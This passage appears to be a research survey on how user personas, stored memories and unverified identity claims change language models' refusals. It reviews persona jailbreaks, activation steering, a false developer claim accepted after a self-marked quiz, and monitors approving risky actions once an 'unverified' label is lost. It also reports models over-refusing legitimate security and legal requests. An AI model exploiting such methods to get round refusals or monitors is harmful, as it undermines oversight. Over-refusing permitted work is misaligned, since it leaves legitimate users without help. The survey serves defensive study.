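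Developers can inspect a memory more closely by repeating the task without it and checking whether the agent acts differently. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out the extra computation needed to do this for every memory, since an agent that retrieved ten would have to run the task ten more times. The method could also miss an attack spread across several entries, because removing one might leave enough of the others to produce the same action. Developers could reduce the computation by repeating only tasks that end in something hard to undo, such as a payment, and could remove all the memories from unconfirmed sources together in each repeat.

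## How a model's picture of the user changes what it refuses

Screening can keep a hostile instruction or a false payment detail out of a memory store. It is less effective against an entry that only describes the user, such as a note that she is curious and loves science. Such an entry contains no instructions and may be true, but it could still affect which of her requests the assistant refuses.

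The *user persona* is the model's picture of who is asking. The *assistant persona* is the character the model adopts in a conversation. A user who writes that she is generous is trying to change the user persona, and one who asks the assistant to talk like a pirate is changing the assistant persona. Researchers often call both "persona", which makes their results easy to mix up. Custom instructions can affect both.

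### Requests from altruistic and selfish users

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's willingness to answer harmful requests depends on the user persona. The researchers worked mainly with Llama 2 13B chat, an open, safety-trained model from Meta. They took their requests from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests on subjects such as identity theft, hacking and hate speech. The model refused all of these as written, so the researchers had another model reword them to sound less blatant and kept 100 for the test. About one in ten lost its harmful meaning when reworded, which left a small set of harmless requests for comparison.

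With no information about the user, Llama answered 39% of the 100 requests. A second model judged the responses and counted a request as answered if the response began to answer it or showed willingness to do so.

The researchers then introduced user personas in two ways. The first was to put about 100 plain-text statements before the request, all written in the first person and describing the same trait, such as curiosity or selfishness.

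The second was *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal state directly. Llama 2 13B passes text through 40 layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find a direction for "selfish", the researchers turned each statement into a yes-or-no question about the user. They recorded the activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and averaged the differences:

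*v* = mean(*h*(yes) − *h*(no)).

While the model processed a harmful request, they either added this direction to its activations or subtracted it:

*h′* = *h* + *v*  or  *h′* = *h* − *v*.

Adding it steers the model towards treating the user as selfish, and subtracting it steers the model away. The researchers tried every second layer from 5 to 39 and chose layer 13, where steering worked best.

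The table shows the share of requests that Llama answered. The last row is a control, a user who prefers coffee to tea.

| User persona | Described in text | Steered towards | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Power-avoidant | 39% | 41% | 35% |
| Law-abiding | 35% | 38% | 34% |
| Close-minded | 28% | 31% | 48% |
| Selfish | 27% | 23% | 53% |
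| Power-seeking | 26% | 30% | 42% |
| Unlawful | 13% | 32% | 48% |
| Prefers coffee | 42% | 45% | 40% |

Unflattering descriptions made the model more cautious. It answered only 13% of requests from a user who claimed to be unlawful, a third of its usual rate. Flattering descriptions had little effect, with altruistic statements leaving the rate almost unchanged. Only curiosity raised it noticeably, to four percentage points above the coffee drinker's rate.

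The highest rate, 53%, came from steering away from selfishness. Steering towards altruism, which should be much the same thing, had no effect, and none of the four favourable directions exceeded the coffee drinker's 45%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that the model is more willing to help an altruistic user than a selfish one. That is true of the steered model (38% against 23%), but only because the selfish persona lowers the rate.

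Each rate is based on 100 requests, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. Comparisons between conditions are somewhat more precise because every condition used the same requests. The larger effects are probably real, but a difference of three or four points could easily be chance.

A smaller test on Google's Gemma 7B gave less clear results. The researchers counted a request as answered if steering at any of the layers they tried produced an answer. Gemma answered 81% of requests when steered towards altruism and 64% when steered away, as expected. But the coffee direction made a larger difference, 78% against 58%, and Gemma answered more requests when steered towards a power-seeking user. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction represents.

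### Why steering did more than text

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model is more sceptical of people who claim virtues than of people who admit to faults. In support of this, written statements, flattering or not, tended to make the model refuse harmless requests too, while steering mainly affected harmful ones. The model may also have treated a hundred sentences of self-description before a question as a sign of a trick, because it is an odd way to write.

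Steering changes the model's activations partway through its computation, as if the model had already inferred something about the user, so there is no stated claim that the model could treat as unreliable.

The researchers used Patchscopes, which copies activations from one prompt into another so that the model describes their content, to see what had changed. After they steered the model away from selfishness, it interpreted harmful requests more innocently. For example, it described a request for misinformation about a current event as coming from someone who wanted a "fictional study" to make readers think critically. The steering therefore seems to change how the model interprets the request, and harmless true memories might also lead it to interpret requests more charitably.

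Steering away from selfishness may also weaken refusal more directly. The researchers computed a direction for refusing to answer, and its cosine similarity with the selfish direction was 0.88, so subtracting one subtracts much of the other. Part of this similarity comes from the method, because directions built on the answer "yes" resembled each other whatever the question was about. Subtracting the refusal direction raised the rate only to 42%, so the overlap does not seem to explain the whole effect.

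The comparison between steering and text was also not quite equivalent. Steering could subtract a trait such as selfishness, but the researchers did not test text in which users deny being selfish.

An attacker who can only write to a profile cannot steer the model, because steering requires access to the activations, which users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini do not have. People who run an open model on their own computers have that access, but they could interfere with its refusals without inventing a user. The 53% therefore shows that refusals can depend on something like a user persona inside the model, but it is weak evidence of how well a false profile would work.

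The text results are a better guide to profile injection, and their largest gain was seven points. A real profile might produce a larger gain because the assistant's software supplies it as background, separately from the user's request. Including a claim of profession or authority might also increase the gain, because it gives the model a more specific reason to answer than a claim of good character does.

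The unflattering personas suggest a different attack, in which an outsider plants a memory saying that the user breaks the law. This might make the assistant refuse reasonable requests. The victim would lose no data, but the assistant would become less useful for no visible reason. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not test this with a memory store, but the fall from 39% to 13% suggests that it would be easier to make a model refuse more often than to make it refuse less often.

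### Steering the assistant's own character

In their June workshop paper *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered the assistant persona instead, using two newer and smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. To find a "compliant" direction, they compared each model's activations when told to answer everything fully with its activations when told to be evasive. They then added the direction at layer 20 while the model responded to 313 harmful requests.

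Llama's refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but automated judges flagged only 42% of its responses as harmful. The other 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off the subject. The steered model stayed coherent on 50 harmless questions. Qwen's refusals fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Zhong and Li then tried to reverse the effect by removing the persona direction from the activations:

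*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v̂*) *v̂*,

where *v̂* is the persona direction scaled to a length of one. The product *h* · *v̂* measures how far the activations extend along that direction. Subtracting that amount leaves none of the direction in the activations and does not affect the rest. When the researchers did this at layer 20, Llama's refusals returned to 96.8%. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left them at 1.6%.

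The 96.8% is less informative than it looks, because the researchers had also added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there undid the change before any later layer could use it. Layer 22 is a better test because two more layers had processed the altered activations by then. Removing the direction at layer 22 brought refusals back to 85.9%, and removing it at layer 24 brought them back to 49.8%. Presumably, adding the direction had by then affected other parts of the activations, which the removal could not repair. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because the researchers did not add it until layer 20.

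When Zhong and Li added the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona push, Llama still refused only 2.6% of requests. When they added it at layers 22 and 24, refusals rose to 65.5%. They conclude that the steered model still computes that it should refuse, but that the compliant persona prevents this from affecting the answer. This is compatible with previous work on Llama 2, in which Ghandeharioun and colleagues could recover harmful answers from earlier layers even when the final response was a refusal.

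The compliant direction is also only weakly opposed to the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity in Llama was −0.18, and exact opposites would give −1. A strong push along the compliant direction would still reduce the model's activation along the refusal direction, but probably not by enough to explain such a large drop in refusals.

These results are good evidence that something other than a refusal signal can override refusal in the two models, but they don't show whether a written profile can do so. The researchers changed the assistant persona and used user-persona directions only to help set the steering strength. They did not check whether any written description moves the activations as far as the steering did. They also did not remove the persona direction from an unsteered model, so it is unclear how much its ordinary refusals depend on that direction. Testing the effect of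 written profiles would require giving the model a range of them, measuring how far each one moves the activations, and checking whether refusals change to match.

### Persona prompts as jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and many jailbreaks work by giving the assistant a new character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the questions. The persona prompts came from an earlier collection of characters chosen because they were likely to comply, so an ordinary role such as a pirate or a poet would presumably have much less effect.

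A model can also refuse far less often without giving many more harmful answers. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents persona prompts that cut GPT-4o mini's refusals on AdvBench from 98.7% to 1.3%. But the share of harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%, because the model mostly stopped refusing but avoided the harmful content in some other way. On a second set of requests, harmful answers rose from 22.5% to 28.8%, still far less than the fall in refusals would suggest. The results of *Who's asking?* need similar caution, because its judge measured willingness to answer, not whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm.

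The personas were more harmful when combined with other jailbreaks. One existing jailbreak drew harmful answers to 48.1% of the AdvBench requests from GPT-4o mini, and to 68.1% when Zhang and colleagues added a persona. On GPT-4o, adding a persona raised the rate from 54.6% to 71.2%. A persona that looks harmless when tested alone could therefore still help an attacker who combines it with another jailbreak.

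The assistant persona can also shift during a conversation, even if a company has fixed it in the system prompt. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a personality, added misleading conversation history, and had the models fill in personality questionnaires before and after. On their scale, 100 means that every targeted trait moved to the opposite extreme. On one questionnaire, DeepSeek-V3 scored 95.6 and GPT-4o 89.9, while a model built for role-play scored 45.0. Such shifts would matter to a company running a mental-health service or a tutor meant to be patient. But these scores don't measure refusals, and a model that describes itself as disagreeable might refuse more requests.

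*Persona Attack* (Park, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as memory injection and reports success rates of up to 95%. "Memory" here means the context of the current conversation, not a lasting store, so the result does not show that a jailbreak can persist into a new chat.

None of these researchers placed a persona in a memory store. Doing so seems possible, because a saved standing instruction could describe a character. But a memory writer that condenses text might drop the part that makes the persona work, and a product's filters might reject the persona.

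A persona can also make a model refuse more. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, told models to act as a safety monitor. In their main comparison, the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak attempts, rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A very short version of the persona raised the rate half as much.

The persona's benefit depended on the model. With it, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 19.0% to 29.1%, while Mistral 7B's stayed at 68.4%. Two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the requests, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues think this training had erased the models' earlier safety training, so the persona had nothing to strengthen.

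The expert personas that the researchers tested also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%, and longer versions lowered it to 66.3%. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues trained a small add-on called PRISM to apply persona-like behaviour only when it helps. On Qwen2.5 7B, PRISM raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench from 55.7% to 62.0% without lowering MMLU accuracy, but on Llama it left refusals unchanged.

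### Keeping the assistant in character

Lu and colleagues looked for a way to hold a model to its usual persona without relying on a prompt. They recorded activations while the three models played up to 275 roles, and again while they answered as themselves. They then took the difference between the average activations for the normal assistant and for the roles, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant's end of this axis, while roles such as ghost and bard lie far from it.

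Conversations without a jailbreak can also move a model along this axis. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant's end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. The further a model was from the assistant's end after playing a role, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question next (correlation between 0.39 and 0.52), though drift did not always lead to harm.

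*Activation capping* sets a limit on this movement. If *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of one, and τ is the lowest position allowed, the rule is

*h′* = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

Suppose the limit is 5. If the activations are at 7 on the axis, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If they are at 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds three units of *v* and brings them back to 5. Unlike ordinary steering, capping doesn't change the activations while they are in their normal range.

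Lu and colleagues applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not drop overall. In one conversation, the capped Qwen still agreed to play a broker of insider information, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

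After a 60% reduction, a set of jailbreaks that worked 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time. The researchers also picked the best of many settings using the same kinds of test that they report, so the result on new jailbreaks could be somewhat worse. They did not test the largest commercial models or any reasoning models. Only whoever runs the model can apply capping, so OpenAI or Google could use it, but a business that builds an assistant on a rented model could not.

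It is also uncertain whether capping would help against a false user profile, which Lu and colleagues did not test. Capping detects when a model moves away from its usual character, as it does in a persona jailbreak. A profile that makes the user seem trustworthy need not cause that shift. The model could remain a polite, helpful assistant and still answer a harmful question because the user appears to have a good reason for asking.

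## Claims of identity that no one has checked

A model cannot check whether the owner of a profile is a doctor, a security tester or one of the model's developers, because both the claim and any evidence the user offers reach it as text. A staff number typed into a chat looks the same whether it is real or invented.

Ignoring all such claims would hurt people who are telling the truth. A nurse may need to know when a dose becomes dangerous, and someone defending a company's network has to study the software that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from student teams defending computer systems in a competition. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and uselessly vague answers as refusals. When students wanted help making a system harder to break into, the rate was 43.8%.

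A profile can also contain a role that the user never claimed. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) studied how personalised models invent facts about users. If a user often asks about medicines for a sick parent, the model might record in its memory store that the user is a pharmacist.

### A test that the model sets and marks

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tried to get five models to accept a user's false claim that he had been on the team that developed the model. The user first asked whether the model could verify this from the conversation alone, then asked it to write ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. He gave answers that the researchers had prepared outside the model, using public documentation and detailed engineering explanations, and asked for a verdict of "Verified", "Not Verified" or "Cannot Verify". Llama 3.2 went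 through a longer version of this procedure.

All five models rejected the claim on its own, but three accepted it after the test. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 returned "Verified", and Qwen welcomed the user back to the team. Llama concluded that the user was its original developer. Claude refused to set a test because it could not check the answers, while ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model, so their results show that a model can accept such a claim, but not how often this happens.

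Each of the three models wrote its own questions, decided what a good answer would look like and marked the answers. Some of Mistral's questions were about undisclosed datasets and internal tools, and Mistral had no record of the correct answers. A detailed, confident reply was enough to pass. Harder questions would not have fixed this, because a user can get expert answers from a colleague, a leaked document or another model.

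The false verdict does not seem to have removed any restrictions. According to Qwen's and Mistral's own replies, it changed neither their safety rules nor the information they would disclose. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong. Sending the same restricted requests before and after the verdict would have been a better test. Llama was tested more directly and still refused to provide server names, passwords for software services and other secrets. Its replies did include supposed hidden details of the system it was running on, but some of them did not match the researchers' computer.

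### Lawyers who state their role

In another experiment, a claim of authority made models less helpful. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They used 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous, 200 in each of five categories: violence, sexual, harmful, illegal and unethical.

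The models received each prompt on its own and again with an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. The table shows how the supreme-court claim changed the share of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% → 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
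| Apertus 8B | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

The increases for Llama, Gemma and Apertus are statistically significant in all three languages. The defence-lawyer claim, which the researchers tested only in English, also raised these models' refusal rates to between 11% and 15%. Across all five categories in English, the two claims multiplied these three models' refusals by 1.4 to 2.6. Kucherenko and colleagues describe the overall effect as a 2- to 20-fold increase, but the largest multiples come from cases where a model had refused almost nothing before, such as Apertus in French.

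Apertus refused far more often in French after the claim but hardly more often in German, while Llama's refusals rose more in German than in French. The researchers' conclusion that the effect is much weaker in German therefore doesn't fit the Llama results.

In a June version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, illegal-category prompts drew the most refusals in English, but the claims had their largest relative effect on sexual prompts. Apertus refused 4 of the 200 sexual prompts without a claim and 34 when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer. In German, the supreme-court claim raised Llama's refusals in this category from 6% to 59%. A lawyer working on a sexual-offence case could therefore get much less help by following the usual advice to state their role.

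The researchers also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. With the supreme-court claim, Llama's refusals in English rose from 18.8% to 69.0%, and Apertus's in French from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the claim, so the effect on Gemma did not appear with real court documents.

Campbell and colleagues had found something similar with larger models. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Refusals fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed these statements, so the statements themselves explain part of the difference. Students may also have explained themselves more when a request looked suspicious. The averages imply that only about 6% of the requests contained such a statement, so this result rests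 on far fewer than 2,390 cases.

### Why the results differ

Abbas and Xu recorded whether a model accepted an identity, while the other two teams recorded whether it helped with a request. A model could accept that someone is a lawyer and still refuse to help. A bare claim did not earn trust in any of the three studies, but in Abbas and Xu's experiment the test changed the verdict. By the end of the test, the model was judging a set of expert answers to its own questions, which is easier to get wrong than judging an unsupported claim.

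Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a claim might backfire. Mentioning authorisation may mark a request as sensitive, or models may have learned that attackers often pose as security researchers.

The legal study gives some evidence on the second explanation, because it also tested a known jailbreak that told the model to ignore its restrictions. The jailbreak raised Llama's English refusals to 27.5%, well above the rate for either legal claim, as one would expect if the model had learned to recognise tricks. But Gemma refused only 9.3% of prompts after the jailbreak, compared with 21.8% after the supreme-court claim. Gemma therefore does not seem to treat the legal claim as just another jailbreak, although the jailbreak may also have overcome some refusals Gemma would otherwise have made.

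Kucherenko and colleagues used only harmless prompts, so their results do not show whether a false legal claim would help someone get a harmful request answered. The claim's placement may also matter. In the legal study, it was in the user's own message. Software can also present a claim as background, as it does with a stored memory, and models may then be more likely to accept it.

### When the word "unverified" disappears

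*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested this with safety monitors, models that approve or refuse an AI agent's proposed actions. A monitor often reads another model's note instead of the original conversation. Hu wrote 40 proposed actions acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data.

Some notes did not mention permission. Others included a statement that the action was authorised, either labelled as a planning agent's unverified claim or with that label removed. The table shows how often five of the eleven monitors approved the actions.

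| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim without the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

The label made a large difference for the first four monitors, but not for Qwen2.5 3B, which approved almost everything that came with a claim even with the label. The label also made some monitors too cautious. Llama approved 70% of a set of harmless actions without the label and only 40% with it.

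An unsupported claim of authorisation also made models more likely to approve openly harmful requests. Nine open models approved an average of 15.6% of 754 such requests without the claim, and 29.8% when a note included the claim that a supervisor had reported the action as authorised.

This is the opposite of what happened to the lawyers. The position of the claim could explain the difference, but so could the task, because Hu's monitors only had to approve or refuse, while the legal models had to write an answer. No experiment here tests the two separately. If position matters, stored memories are a particular concern.

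Hu then examined how often the label disappears when nobody is trying to remove it. Five models each compressed 50 notes for storage in an agent's memory. The best model lost the meaning of "unverified" in 36% of its notes, and the worst lost it in 90%. Models that summarised notes without compressing them for memory lost it in only 10% to 13% of cases.

In a full chain, one model summarised the note, a second compressed it for memory and a third decided. Three monitors approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the label was intact, but between 57% and 81% after the chain.

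A better summariser kept some wording about verification in 98% of notes, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated that the action was authorised and added at the end that verification was unavailable, so the warning no longer clearly applied to the claim. Hu used mostly small open models, and a commercial product might preserve such warnings better.

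### A claim that becomes a fact

Hu tested memory that agents use to pass on work, not a personal assistant's memory store, so the following example is an illustration.

A man tells his assistant that he is an anaesthetist and asks about a sedative. The assistant replies that it cannot confirm his job and gives him only general safety information. The memory writer then summarises the conversation as "User is an anaesthetist". The entry doesn't record that the claim came from the man himself, or that the assistant had declined to rely on it.

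In April, he asks what dose of the sedative would put an adult to sleep. He doesn't mention his job, but the retrieval step fetches the entry because it concerns a related subject. The model now has his question and a plain statement that the user is an anaesthetist. It might give him the figures it withheld in January, although nobody has checked his claim since. Or it might become more cautious, as the models did with the lawyers.

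An assistant that regularly rewrites its summary of the user could lose the warning at each rewrite. Suppose the chance of losing it each time is 36%, the lowest rate Hu measured for memory compression. After three rewrites, the chance that it is gone is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%. This assumes the rewrites are independent, which may be too pessimistic, since a clearly worded warning might survive them all. But once the warning is gone, later rewrites cannot restore it from the summary alone.

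Better wording is only a partial solution. When Hu replaced "unverified" with "requester-reported", Qwen2.5 14B approved 87% of the risky actions instead of 16%. A provenance label that records who made a claim may therefore do little unless it also says that nobody has confirmed it. Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims removed the effect of a lost label in two models, but increased it in another and made Llama refuse many legitimate actions.

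Abbas and Xu recommend storing a role as a record with four fields: the role, who issued it, how well someone has checked it, and when it expires. The man's record would contain "anaesthetist", "user" and "unconfirmed". Text from the user or the model could not change the second and third fields, so neither a summary nor a successful quiz could upgrade the claim. But if the software turned the record back into a sentence for the model, the model could still ignore the warning, as Qwen2.5 3B did. It would be safer for the software itself to read the record and decide which restrictions apply.

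### Verification outside the model

OpenAI does something like this for cybersecurity. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. Many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), which helps explain the demand for the programme.

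Applicants may have to prove their identity and describe their organisation, its security expertise and the work they want to do. They must also agree to a policy against cyber abuse. OpenAI reviews each application, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Approval applies to an account or workspace. Reduced refusals are off by default there, and an administrator chooses which employees or projects can use them.

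The two levels of access are Daybreak Blue, for work such as analysing malware and checking that a repair has fixed a flaw, and Daybreak Red, for advanced security testing. In late November 2026, only approved organisations could apply for Red. At that time, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards unless the user had Red.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol itself could still refuse. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as ones about getting past a login, Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available through Red that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

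For the most sensitive requests, Red users get access to a different model. That access does not depend on what users tell the original model about themselves, so nobody can get it by writing "verified security tester" in a profile. OpenAI's figures measure how much each level unlocks, but not how accurately its reviewers identify honest applicants.

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model more tightly than OpenAI did, with only about 40 organisations able to use it in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A smaller group is easier to supervise but leaves out many legitimate defenders. OpenAI's approach includes more of them, but also gives criminals more accounts to target.

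### Stolen accounts and other remaining risks

Verifying the identity of someone who applies for an account does not show who is using it today. A thief who takes over an approved account gets its access without passing any identity check. OpenAI therefore began requiring stronger login protection in June 2026 for individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models. Since September, all individual Daybreak accounts have required a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but it would not necessarily stop someone who controls a computer where the user has already logged in.

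An approved user can also misuse their access. A professional tester with permission to attack one company's systems may attack another's without permission. OpenAI forbids this, monitors use and makes customers responsible for staying within their authorised scope, but requests for authorised and unauthorised attacks can look identical. It also bans customers from sharing or reselling access, because that would let people use the models without passing the checks.

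OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry added risks from misuse and misaligned behaviour. It encourages customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and to keep agents away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

Even when the user has been verified, the assistant may still read unverified text. If a hostile document planted an instruction in a vetted tester's memory store, the assistant could later follow that instruction under the tester's reduced restrictions.

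## Personalised and stateless assistants given the same harmful requests

An assistant's refusals can also weaken when every account is genuine and every memory is true. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared stateless assistants with ones that remembered harmless facts about their users. The assistants with memory answered more harmful requests in every combination of model and memory system. By contrast, a study of AI agents two months later found that a few lines about the user made most of the agents slightly less likely to complete harmful tasks.

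### How a true memory can excuse a harmful request

One of the invented users in the first study, Audrey, loves hiking. When she sent a personalised assistant a harmful request about fire, its software retrieved memories of her hikes. The assistant interpreted the request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions, while the stateless assistant refused.

Guo and colleagues call this *intent legitimation*, where a model treats a harmful request as justified because true, harmless memories make it look innocent. Audrey's memories are accurate and nobody planted them, so a filter that looks for false or hostile entries finds nothing. On AdvBench, the share of Audrey's harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 5.8% when the assistant used A-Mem, one of the memory systems in the study.

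To measure the effect more widely, the researchers built PS-Bench, a test of 750 requests from existing safety collections, in eight categories such as self-harm, financial crime and hate speech. Ten invented users each have a long history of conversations about work, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems stored these histories differently, and each retrieved three memories per request. The stateless assistant received the same instructions without any information about the user. An automatic judge counted an attack as successful if the response accepted the harmful request and gave details that could help someone carry it out.

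The table shows the average attack success rate for each model, with the memory systems that had the lowest and highest rates.

| Model | Stateless | Lowest with memory | Highest with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.50% | 24.51% (A-Mem) | 29.33% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.13% | 26.79% (Mem0) | 29.66% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.75% | 19.89% (Mem0) | 24.91% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.63% | 13.95% (Mem0) | 22.23% (A-Mem) |
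| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00% | 21.41% (Mem0) | 30.93% (LDAgent) |

The smallest increase was 3.7 percentage points (15.8% relative), on GPT-4o-mini with Mem0. The largest was 21.9 points (243.7% relative), on DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent. DeepSeek's relative increase is so large partly because it started from a low rate. With memory, its highest rate was close to GPT-4o-mini's.

The smallest increases could be measurement error. The judge disagreed with human annotators on about 3.7% of 160 responses, and an appendix gives GPT-4o-mini's stateless rate as 19.00% instead of 23.13%. Each discrepancy is about as large as the smallest increase, but far too small to explain a rise of 10 or 20 points.

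The averages also combine categories with very different results. DeepSeek answered 1% of the self-harm requests without memory and between 20.4% and 39.8% with it. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate for requests about abuse was already 52% without memory, and four of the five memory systems slightly lowered it.

The requests in PS-Bench vary in how dangerous they are. In one privacy example, a user filling in a form asks what address the assistant has on record. Giving people their own address is an ordinary use of memory, although it would be harmful if someone else had got into the account. When the researchers added invented personal details to the histories, the success rate for privacy requests rose from 7.4% to 26.8% on GPT-4o with A-Mem. This may be mainly because the assistant now had an address to give.

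### Memories that match the request

Audrey's hikes make a question about fire look innocent because people light fires outdoors. To test whether the subject of a memory matters, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, shortage of money and loneliness. They assigned each theme to two users and gave each user five conversations. Success rates rose mainly for requests related to the theme, such as requests about financial crime for users with money worries. For other requests, they stayed about the same or fell.

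However, the researchers compared these results with those of the stateless assistant, not with those from the same users' original memories, so the pattern combines the effects of the new theme and of having memories at all. The overall average hardly changed. On GPT-4o with LDAgent, it rose from 28.55% to 29.19%.

Retrieving ten memories instead of three also raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate by about three percentage points with both LDAgent and MemOS. Keeping three memories and adding a written profile of the user raised it about twice as much, from 28.05% to 33.64% with LDAgent and from 28.73% to 35.38% with MemOS. A summary of the user's character may therefore make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests than several specific memories do.

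The researchers then used a language model to write 1,986 new requests based on the users' lives. Each was a single sentence that hid a harmful aim in something the user could plausibly ask. In one example, a user called Caroline asked about altering a pottery kiln to remove identifying marks from metal. The stateless assistant refused, but the one with memory treated the request as an interesting project and began suggesting changes to the kiln. The memories it had retrieved were about hiking, cycling and camping, which hardly explain the request. In this case, the general impression of a pleasant, outdoorsy person may have mattered more than the subject of the memories.

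On Qwen3-235B, these tailored requests widened the gap between the assistants with memory and the stateless assistant from 10.6 to 14.1 points. The average success rate was 25.4% across three memory systems, compared with 11.4% for the stateless assistant. On GPT-4o-mini, the gap stayed between five and six points because the stateless assistant also answered more of the tailored requests. Guo and colleagues conclude that tailoring makes intent legitimation worse, but their averages support this only for Qwen3-235B.

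The risk also varied between users. Deborah had lost family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support. On Qwen3-235B, the average success rate of her harmful requests was 37.1% with memory and 15.8% without. For Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine, the rates were 13.9% and 6.6%. The researchers suggest that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. But each user had a different set of requests, and on GPT-4o-mini, Deborah's requests succeeded more often than anyone else's even without memory.

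### When the assistant is remembered as a friend

The conversations in PS-Bench come from LoCoMo, a collection of long dialogues between two people. The researchers turned one person into the user and the other into the assistant, which produced some odd memories. In one, a user named Audrey wants to go hiking with the assistant and their dogs, and in another, the assistant enjoys wine tasting and sushi.

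Memories like these could change the assistant persona as well as the user persona, by suggesting to the model that it is an old friend. Lu and colleagues found that models became more likely to answer harmful questions when they moved away from their usual character, which might explain some of the increase in PS-Bench. A real product would seldom store such memories about its assistant. Repeating the test with histories where the assistant is plainly software would show how much of the effect remains.

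Guo and colleagues also looked for signs of intent legitimation in Qwen3-8B's activations. They recorded activations for clearly harmful requests and ordinary ones, then found the direction in which the activations varied most. The harmful requests lay at one end of this direction and the ordinary ones at the other. Requests from PS-Bench lay near the harmful end when the model received them alone, and moved towards the ordinary end when it also received memories retrieved by A-Mem.

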